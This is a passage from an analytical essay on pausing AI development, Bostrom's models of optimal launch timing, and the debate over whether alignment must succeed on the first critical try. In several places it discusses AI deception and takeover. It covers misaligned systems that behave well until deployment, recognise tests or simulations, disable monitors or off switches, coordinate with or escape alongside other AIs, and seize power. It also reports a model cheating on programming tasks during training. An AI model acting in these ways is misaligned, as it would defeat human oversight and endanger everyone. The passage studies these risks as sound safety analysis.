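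Mowshowitz reports that both companies have so far let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. The race model suggests that evaluators could also make the race more dangerous if they revealed how capable each company's AI systems were without showing that the companies were being careful. The model does not cover inspections of safety itself, and these could make an agreement easier to keep.

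Competition law may also make it harder for AI companies to coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes companies' fears that working together on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny. A Lawfare article describes a joint pause as the clearest example of the problem, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their most profitable products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

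### What governments did

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI down. Parekh writes that Washington called the alarm behind Amodei's first essay a hoax. On 29 September the Associated Press reported, in "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution", that the president had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The same day he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast AI advances.

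In late September the White House announced an incident hotline with China and a continuing dialogue on AI, and China confirmed the dialogue in its own statement. Amodei welcomed the hotline. The hotline would help each side find out about an accident, but it does not commit either side to slowing down. A state that declines to slow its own companies also makes it harder for another state to slow its companies, because it gives that state's leaders the same reason to continue.

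The political decision could change. Amodei changed his own position between January and September, and the US government could require what he proposes if it wanted to. People could therefore postpone the threshold date, though nobody has yet agreed to do so.

### Weeks or years?

The pauses of 2026 show that companies can delay parts of their work by weeks, but Amodei's case for pacing depends on gaining a year or two. The short pauses do not establish that this is possible, because a company loses more ground to its rivals the longer it pauses, and a short pause may end before any rival takes advantage of it.

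Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates how little time a 14-day wait for each new generation of models would gain. He assumes that six more generations separate today's AI from the point of no return and that nobody makes any progress during the waits, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous, and the second certainly is, because waiting does not stop Anthropic's researchers from using older models to improve future ones.

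On the same assumptions, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, which is close to what Amodei wants. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. If they are six to twelve months behind and continue at their usual speed, the law can postpone the threshold by at most six to twelve months, however long it makes American companies wait. A two-year delay would require Chinese participation or a larger American lead than Amodei thinks exists.

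AI's help with research is bringing the date forward. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with that help. At double speed, a year's work takes six months, and a six-week delay would recover less than a quarter of the lost time.

### Does paused progress come back later?

Even a long pause might delay the deadline by less than the length of the pause. Developers improve AI by adding chips, finding better algorithms and gathering data, and they could continue all three during a pause in training. When training resumed, they could use everything they had accumulated to make a larger jump than usual. People who worry about this call the unused potential an "overhang".

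How much time a pause gains therefore depends on what it covers. Suppose training pauses for six months, starting two years before the threshold. If all other work continues and developers can make full use of it afterwards, they will catch up and the date won't move. If they recover half of the lost progress, the date moves by three months. If chip production and research stop as well, it could move by the full six. A pause that begins just before the threshold always gains some time, since nobody crosses while it lasts, but the jump in capability afterwards may be more dangerous because researchers would have fewer intermediate systems to learn from.

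The pauses of 2026 probably fall somewhere in the middle. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Some of the capability research they would have done is lost. But a company can use its chips for something else while training is on hold. Siddiqui reports that in September, demand for OpenAI's newest model was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI could use chips it didn't need for training to serve such customers, and spend their payments on more chips.

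Companies could also make up the time lost to a waiting period between generations. A company that expects to wait 90 days after each new model has a reason to train fewer, larger ones. Amodei's fifth principle would avoid this by blocking the training or deployment of models above set levels of capability unless their safety had improved to match. A company with more accumulated chips would reach the next level sooner, but it would still have to show that its system was safe before going further. Such a rule needs a measure of capability that regulators can check. OpenAI has proposed perplexity and published its own results, but Webtekno notes that the figures come from the company's internal code and nobody outside can verify them.

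## If the date can be moved, how long is it worth waiting?

If people can postpone the threshold, they have to decide when to stop postponing it. Each year of waiting may make the eventual launch of a superintelligence safer, but it also delays whatever good a safe one would do, such as curing diseases that kill people in the meantime. Solving alignment first is then one of several possible answers to how much risk to accept, and when.

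### A rule for when to stop

Let *r*(*t*) be the probability that launching at time *t* causes a catastrophe, and suppose that each year of waiting loses a share *m* of the benefit. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a successful launch today is worth 1, the expected value of launching at time *t* is

*V*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) · (1 − *r*(*t*)).

Waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate *m*. If the risk is falling, waiting also increases the second factor, the chance of success, at the proportional rate −*r*′(*t*)/(1 − *r*(*t*)), where *r*′(*t*) is the yearly change in risk. Waiting therefore pays as long as

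−*r*′(*t*)/(1 − *r*(*t*)) > *m*.

Suppose only people who live to see the launch benefit from it. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so *m* is 0.7%. If the risk is currently 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56 percentage points a year. A year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut the risk only to 19.7%.

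The rule can end the wait too early because it is based only on the next step. If the risk stays at 20% for the first year and drops to 10% during the second, waiting one year gains nothing, but launching after two years is worth 0.9 × e^(−0.014), or about 0.89, compared with 0.80 for launching at once.

People who use different values of *m* will stop at different levels of risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Safety research could then backfire. Suppose a developer would launch at a 20% risk of catastrophe but not at 40%. A technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% would lead the developer to launch, raising the risk humanity faces from that developer from zero to 20%.

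### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a "person-affecting" standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day, and without some medical revolution everyone now alive will die too.

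In his first model, the only choices are to launch now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at risk *r* raises life expectancy if (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Waiting might reduce the risk, so these figures do not mean that anyone should launch at such a risk.

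The second model adds waiting. People die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, until the launch, and safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
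| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

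Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future makes people wait longer in this model, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, someone should never launch if the risk is 50% and safety isn't improving. But if life after a successful launch is also much better than life now, discounting the future can shorten the wait, because people want the better life sooner. Risk aversion makes most waits a little longer.

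If the risk starts at 20% or more and safety work removes 10% of it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is between about 18% and 22%. This assumes a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and moderate risk aversion. That level of risk would meet Yudkowsky's survival standard, but few people would say alignment is solved when the chance of extinction is one in five.

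These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. His model uses 2.5% because a constant rate of 1 in 40 produces the right average lifespan. But the model applies that rate equally at every age, so far too many people die in the first few years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8 months. With the death rate *m* at 0.7%, the simple rule gives about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still far longer than 8 months.

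### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Since researchers learn most from the real system and can use it as an assistant, Bostrom also models moderate safety progress before AGI exists, followed by a burst that soon slows down. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls as follows:

- by 10% a year until AGI arrives;
- at a rate of 70% a year for the next 3.6 months;
- by 25% over the following year;
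- by 10% a year for five more years;
- by 2% a year after that.

He calculates how long developers should pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. He also calculates the best launch date if they can bring AGI forward.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause if AGI arrives on schedule | Best launch date if developers can hurry, relative to AGI's scheduled arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 5 years before |
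| 5% | 1.5 months | 4.7 years before |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 11 months before |
| 80% | 3 years | 3 years after |

If the initial risk is 20%, developers who can hurry should build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. That pause would cut the risk to about 10.5% (20% × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75), whereas five years of work without AGI would cut it only to 11.8% (20% × 0.9^5). This is why Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment.

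In Bostrom's model, launching AGI four years sooner justifies about two extra percentage points of risk. If AGI arrived on schedule and developers paused for the recommended 3.6 months, the risk would be about 8.2%. Bostrom assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large if researchers had no time to prepare for it. If they need several years to develop the tests they will run on AGI, hurrying would waste part of the opportunity.

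The lower death rate weakens the case for hurrying too. With *m* at 0.7% and no discounting, the best time to launch under the simple rule is after about 6.3 years in this scenario, at a risk of about 6%. Developers could work for five years before AGI arrives and then pause for 1.3, or build AGI at once and pause for all 6.3, and the total reduction in risk would be the same. But if something prevents the pause, developers who hurried will launch at a risk of 20%, compared with 11.8% for those who worked for five years first. A strong preference for having the better life sooner would restore some of the case for speed.

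Bostrom also considers what developers should do if they don't know the risk. He supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and that a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk starts at 50%. By Bayes' rule, passing a test at the outset would lower it to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%. Developers should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so they need a policy for responding to evidence more than a date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch systems that look safe sooner.

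The tests are noisy, but riskier systems fail them more often. That would no longer hold if a misaligned system recognised a test and behaved well until deployment. Developers would then become more confident after a series of passes, even though no one was safer.

### When future generations count

More than two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* how many future lives delay could prevent. If humanity eventually settles the local group of galaxy clusters, about 10 billion people might live around each of its 10 trillion stars. By his most conservative estimate, every second of delay loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives.

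Bostrom argued that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict, even though the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a year's delay loses one billionth of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

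Under the stopping rule, the length of the wait depends heavily on which people are counted. The next table assumes that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% with each year of waiting. The third row counts all future generations but adds an illustrative 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first.

| What a year of waiting costs | *m* | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
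|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's constant death rate for people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 5 months |
| The actual share of people who die each year | 0.7% | 6% | 11 years |
| A yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| One billionth of the future | 0.0000001% | about 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

The first wait is slightly shorter than Bostrom's 8 months because the simple rule does not count the years people enjoy while waiting. Safety research is unlikely to keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for 160 years, so the last row is not a realistic forecast. But it shows that even someone who would accept a delay of millions of years might not need one. The third row shows that concern for future generations does not justify waiting indefinitely if waiting has dangers of its own.

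Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. His 2026 paper calculates that balance. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a striking evolution in his thinking. The paper does change his emphasis, but the trade-off is the one he described in 2003. He had also planned to analyse timing for future generations in the paper, but set this aside to keep it from growing even longer.

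### Can developers pause at the last moment?

The advice to slow down just before deployment is useful only if someone can follow it. Bostrom thinks the safest pause, with the fewest side effects, is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Like Amodei, he puts any such lead at a few months. That might be enough for a pause of 3.6 months but not for one of 1.3 years.

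Longer pauses would need government action, and Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less careful countries, or exempt military projects. A temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. He stresses that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

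Bostrom's model also puts all the danger from AGI at the moment of launch, although a system past the threshold might escape during the pause. To account for this, the stopping rule can add the yearly chance of a catastrophic escape to *m*. Starting from a risk of 20% with AGI already built, the first 3.6 months of pausing would remain worthwhile even if that chance were well over 10% a year, because safety improves so quickly in that period. But with his 2.5% death rate and no discounting, an escape risk of a little over 2% a year would make it not worth continuing through the following year. Waiting before AGI exists carries no such risk, which is a reason to do more of the waiting then.

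### Would people accept the gamble?

Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised moral objections. One pointed out that people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. The reader also thought the surgery comparison omitted the patient's right to decide. Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision and that an analysis of the risks could inform it. He added that people care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that AI might help people understand the world better.

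Bostrom's reply about the patient is incomplete, because a patient who dislikes the odds can refuse the operation, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. He acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor would generally gain from an earlier launch, while people who are young and comfortable have less reason to hurry. Any single date therefore imposes the gamble some people prefer on everyone else.

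Also, most people probably would not accept the odds. Bostrom says that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his model of risk aversion gives the same result. But applying that model to his first comparison, between 40 years of life and 1,400, lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Anyone who would refuse an even chance of death or 1,400 years of life is much more cautious than the model assumes.

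Another reader objected to considering only people now alive, and compared it to working out what someone should do if they did not care about killing others. The reader argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Under Bostrom's model, a very slim chance would not be enough, because the probability of success must be at least 40/1,400, or about 3%. But if people in 1900 had faced a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, the gamble would have been worth taking under the model. Had they taken it, probably nobody alive today would have been born.

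A third reader answered that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Bostrom himself would not endorse the person-affecting standpoint all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. That is a reasonable way to study a complicated moral question, but it means the paper's analysis can't establish when anyone should launch.

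The first reader also predicted that people would cite the paper as vague support for acceleration despite its caveats, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. According to Mindplex, the accelerationist who writes as Beff Jezos praised him for endorsing acceleration, while the philosopher Émile Torres condemned the paper. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström also reads it as an argument for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, older than most of the people whose interests the model counts, and his greater worry is that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

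Bostrom acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without AGI, could make it worth waiting for decades, because fewer people would die in the meantime. He calculates this effect but does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, and his argument needs that estimate. Weaker AI might help to find a treatment, in which case people could have some of the benefits of superintelligence while they waited for it to become safe.

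### When "must be solved" follows

If safety research removes the same percentage of the remaining risk each year, each year's work reduces the risk by less than the last. Eventually the reduction is too small to justify another year's delay, and under the rule, the launch goes ahead with some risk left. If *m* is 0.7%, research would have to halve the risk every year to justify waiting until it falls to 1%. If *m* is 2.5%, research would have to remove about 92% of it every year. If research makes no progress, waiting cannot solve alignment, and the choice is between accepting the present risk and never launching.

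People can still insist on solving alignment first if they limit the risk that anyone may impose on humanity, whatever the benefits of a launch. They might set such a limit because future generations count, or because nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives without their consent. If the limit is close to zero, alignment must be solved before launch even if the wait is very long. Without a limit, insisting on a solution first is justified only while the risk keeps falling fast enough to be worth the wait.

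## Does alignment have to succeed on the first try?

The timing models assume that no second launch follows a catastrophe. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this premise, which the deadline argument shares. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. He thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. He expects that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would learn within a hundred years which ideas worked.

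Having one try is different from having a deadline. One reader of Yudkowsky's later writing explained the difference with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send a mission to deflect it, see what happens and send another, they have a deadline but can try as many times as it allows. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they get one try however early they finish it, because they can't see whether it works until the asteroid arrives. "AGI Ruin" describes AI as posing both problems, and Yudkowsky thinks either alone would threaten humanity.

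### What the claim allows people to learn

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky expects people to learn all sorts of things from weaker AIs whose failures they would survive. But he argues that they must then apply those lessons to a stronger system in conditions that no test has reproduced. He returned to this point on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), because he thought critics kept mistaking it for a demand to solve alignment by theory alone.

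A safe experiment always differs in at least one way from the situation it is meant to predict, because it uses an AI that could not take over if it tried. A capable AI may realise this. Yudkowsky compares such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a thief who wants the billion would have good reason to repay the small loan.

"AGI Ruin" adds that some problems may first appear in dangerous systems. One problem it predicts is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If deception appears about halfway through the problems that arise as AI becomes more capable, the rest will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict the right ones, produce them realistically, and find solutions that still worked in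 the dangerous system.

### Two space probes and the Maginot Line

*Irretrievability* illustrates the claim with three disasters. The first is the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions. The engineers had designed it to accept updates so that they could correct mistakes from Earth, but after this mistake they could not send a fix. A misaligned AI could deliberately prevent correction by disabling its monitors or its off switch. One reader objected that the engineers made their error on Earth, where more careful checking could have caught it. The objection is fair, so Viking 1 is better evidence that some mistakes are permanent than that they are unforeseeable.

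The Mars Observer is better evidence about the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with the $813 million probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry very well and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness after the stress of a launch.

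Yudkowsky argues that a gradual takeoff helps only if people can correct their mistakes faster than the situation gets worse. He uses the Maginot Line to answer those who hope it will give them enough time. France began building these fortifications in 1929, applying the lessons of the First World War. It left gaps, partly because its commanders expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell. The invasion was gradual in that one unit crossed the border after another, but France had no time between units to rebuild defences that had taken years to build.

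Some readers objected that the Maginot Line did much of its job, which was to force the German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. The Germans still broke through at the Ardennes, so the objection changes the explanation of France's defeat more than the lesson Yudkowsky draws from it.

These examples show that serious, well-informed people can fail when they have one try. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose three failures. He acknowledges that NASA's methods succeed more often than not. Germany also had only one try at its invasion, and it won. A misaligned AI attempting a takeover might face the same difficulty, since it would be acting in conditions it had never been able to test. That would improve humanity's chances against the first attempt, but another AI could try later.

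Yudkowsky expects worse odds for AI than for a space probe, mainly because AI's builders understand it so poorly. Engineers start a space probe with a design that, according to established science, will work if nothing surprising happens. If someone asked them to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing, they would refuse, because nobody knows what a working one would look like. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is more like the virus. Someone could accept his argument that there is only one try and still think developers understand AI well enough, or can learn to in time.

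### One phrase, two claims

The phrase "first critical try" thus combines two claims:

- **Irreversibility.** If the first AI able to take over is misaligned and acts on it, people do not get to try again.
- **Poor transfer.** What people learn from safe systems will not prepare them well enough for that one.

Carlsmith separates these claims in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison cannot learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. They also get some difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. A failure is worse if it cannot be reversed, but its likelihood depends partly on how well the lessons from practice transfer to the real attempt.

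Transfer can also be poor when a failure is survivable. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed a disputed number. It was a terrible mistake, but humanity survived and the designers could revise their calculations. The deadline argument needs both poor transfer and irreversibility, because people can learn from survivable accidents, and an irreversible failure may be very unlikely if transfer is good.

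### When does the critical try begin?

Carlsmith dates the first critical try from when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover because any attempt would fail. Afterwards, their safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs could have this advantage. He counts copies of a model as a single agent if they are working towards the same outcomes for the world.

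In the simplest case, one AI could take over without help from any other, so disaster requires only that it try. Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let an AI reach this position, and that they have a plausible chance of succeeding. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong compared with each AI by distributing power widely and continually improving defences. This would be difficult if one AI started far ahead of the others or could copy and improve itself very quickly.

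That defence may depend on other AIs. People might need one superintelligence to protect their computers from another, or to supervise one whose behaviour they can't understand. The AIs might then be able to take over by coordinating, even if none could do so alone. People could try to prevent this by relying less on AI agents for defence and more on ordinary tools whose properties they can check, or on AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own. They could also deny the agents private ways to communicate. A disaster would require all the necessary agents to want to take part and manage to coordinate. Carlsmith thinks research on preventing such coordination is neglected. He thinks preventing it could be an important defence against AIs somewhat more capable than humans, but expects this to be difficult with much more capable ones.

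AIs might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a short period. Cutting off their communications would not prevent this, so Carlsmith considers it harder to avoid. The AIs would be very unlikely to all act at the same instant, but a common cause could bring their choices close together. A war or natural disaster might give many AIs a better chance of success at once. One AI's visible attempt might also prompt others to act, because they hoped to share the gains or feared that people would tighten controls after defeating it.

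In the fourth case, uncoordinated attempts spread over a longer period add up to a disaster. The choices can be further apart and less closely connected. But this danger is easier to avoid because people have more time to notice each attempt and recover from it. If they need three months to contain each escaped AI and a new one escapes every six months, they will usually contain one before the next escapes. If one escapes every week, about 13 will be at large at a time. The four cases leave out situations in which people lose control through the wide use of AI without any AI seeking power.

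If a takeover requires several AIs, how much safer that makes people depends on how closely the AIs' choices are related. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 10% chance of seeking power when it gets the opportunity.

| Agents needed for a takeover | Chance of disaster if their choices are independent | Chance if all ten choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
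| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Using ten AI agents to guard one another makes takeover far less likely if their choices are independent, but the extra guards add nothing if developers train all ten by the same method and its flaws affect either all of them or none.

Carlsmith thinks people may not know when the critical try is happening. Successive systems might each have a slightly better chance of taking over, with no obvious moment when the chance became high enough. Surviving the first try doesn't end the danger either, because someone may build a more powerful system next. He also points out that developers can face a critical try before they have to trust an AI's motives. This happens if they rely on the AI being unable to do something, and being wrong would be catastrophic and irreversible.

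### How much carries over from weaker AI?

Yudkowsky's critics within alignment research mostly agree that failure could be irreversible, but reject his pessimism about whether lessons from weaker systems will transfer to more powerful ones. For example, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and thinks there is a good chance that powerful AIs will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses the need to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that "you can’t learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments, including small-scale models of alignment failures.

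Christiano argues that alignment does not have to hold across one enormous leap from weak systems to superhuman ones, because developers train AIs continuously as their abilities grow. He also argues that training rewards AIs for doing impressive work, which makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities until it can overpower everyone. He therefore expects people to see slightly less capable systems before any that could do so. He thinks these earlier AIs will also help with alignment research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped.

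Christiano also answers the argument that deception will hide later problems. He says researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they will probably die whether or not it was hiding other problems. If they solve it, they will be able to see the other problems and work on them. The hidden problems therefore add less difficulty than they seem to. This is a strong reply if the solution to deception transfers to more capable AIs, but whether solutions transfer is part of the dispute.

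Training AIs gradually also doesn't remove the difference between an AI that can't take over and one that can. Suppose that five successive generations would have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95% chance of succeeding at a takeover. A misaligned AI that tries at 20% will probably fail, and people can learn from the attempt. An AI that waits for at least a 90% chance will give no such warning. It might do impressive work while it waits, so rewarding impressive work would not expose it. Gradual progress helps most if some misaligned AIs are impatient, or too clumsy to hide their intentions.

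Christiano is more worried about institutions than about the science. Like Turner, he expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

### Problems that trial and error may miss

People in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong, and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that this process can fail even without a sudden takeoff or a deceptive AI.

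Trial and error fails when people reward the appearance of success. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, and the customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect on AI, because it fixes some problems and makes the others harder to see.

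People may also not know which questions to ask. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works as described, and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. They might ask another AI to suggest the right questions, but they would have to know whether to believe it. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not easily tell a true warning that a powder would explode from a false claim that it would let him see distant enemies, and testing the powder might kill him.

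Even a problem that people could recognise may take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. And some goals can't be reached by trial and error at all. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, people can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants.

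Wentworth concludes that researchers should focus on situations where trial and error fails, because people probably survive the others. This may be good advice about what to work on, but it doesn't establish how likely those situations are. Feedback also varies in quality and speed, and researchers can sometimes improve it, as the report on eliciting latent knowledge did by testing proposals against counterexamples.

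Wentworth admits that organisations hide problems all the time, and explains that humanity has survived this because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. His argument therefore supports the claim about poor transfer, but its most alarming conclusion depends on irreversibility. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) examines the more hopeful possibility that developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that always does. It treats the idea sympathetically, but argues that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

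### Learning something and learning enough

The discussion under *Irretrievability* in 2026 narrowed the disagreement. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky had always been asking whether people could learn enough, while his critics kept answering the question of whether they could learn anything. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

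Another commenter replied that this makes the dispute about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will apply to dangerous ones. He did not think Yudkowsky's post contained any argument that could settle that question. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed in the same discussion. He expects critical tries, but thinks preparation with weaker AIs can substantially change the chance of catastrophe. By preparation he means alignment research, strengthening the world's defences, and getting as much useful work as possible out of weaker AIs. How much it helps will depend on how long people have those AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

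Experience with weaker systems could teach people a lot about alignment and still not teach them enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a superintelligence will have ten independent problems, any of which would be fatal if unsolved, and that this experience gives people a 90% chance of solving each. Their chance of solving all ten is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they have a 99% chance of solving each problem, the overall chance rises to about 90%. It is also 90% if the ten problems share a single cause and people have a 90% chance of fixing it. Yudkowsky's pessimism fits a world with many independent problems, and the optimists' view fits one where a few solutions fix most of the problems, but neither side has measured which is closer to the truth.

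Researchers could improve the odds by making their tests more realistic. One proposal is to train AIs in simulated worlds with fake opportunities to escape or seize power. An AI's behaviour in the simulation should be good evidence of what it would do outside, but only as long as it can't distinguish the fake opportunities from real ones, and a more capable AI may be better at spotting a simulation.

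### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan for developers who do not expect to get alignment right the first time. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early AGI with roughly the ability of a human expert, which developers want to use for alignment research. The essay presents its author's own opinions, but the approach had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research when it was published.

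The plan works as follows:

1. Developers train a general model, then train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. They examine it for misalignment at several points, using many methods at once. These include studying its internal workings and tempting it to misbehave.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, and try again with a different approach.
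4. They repeat this until they see no more warning signs. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment is so hard.
5. They release the model gradually, inside and outside the company, and continue to monitor it. A serious warning sign sends them back to the third step.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

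Developers following this plan need to notice when a training method has failed, even if they have no theory that predicts whether it will work. The plan therefore assumes that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique can reveal this in time. The essay supports this assumption by reporting essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because misalignment that every test missed might never have been noticed. The essay also predates the incidents of 2026.

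Using several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose developers have six tests, each of which catches 60% of dangerously misaligned models. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model will pass all six only 0.4% of the time. If they all miss the same models, it will pass all six 40% of the time. Like the Superalignment plan, the essay proposes trying the tests on deliberately misaligned models. Catching all of these models would be only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in many ways that researchers have not tried.

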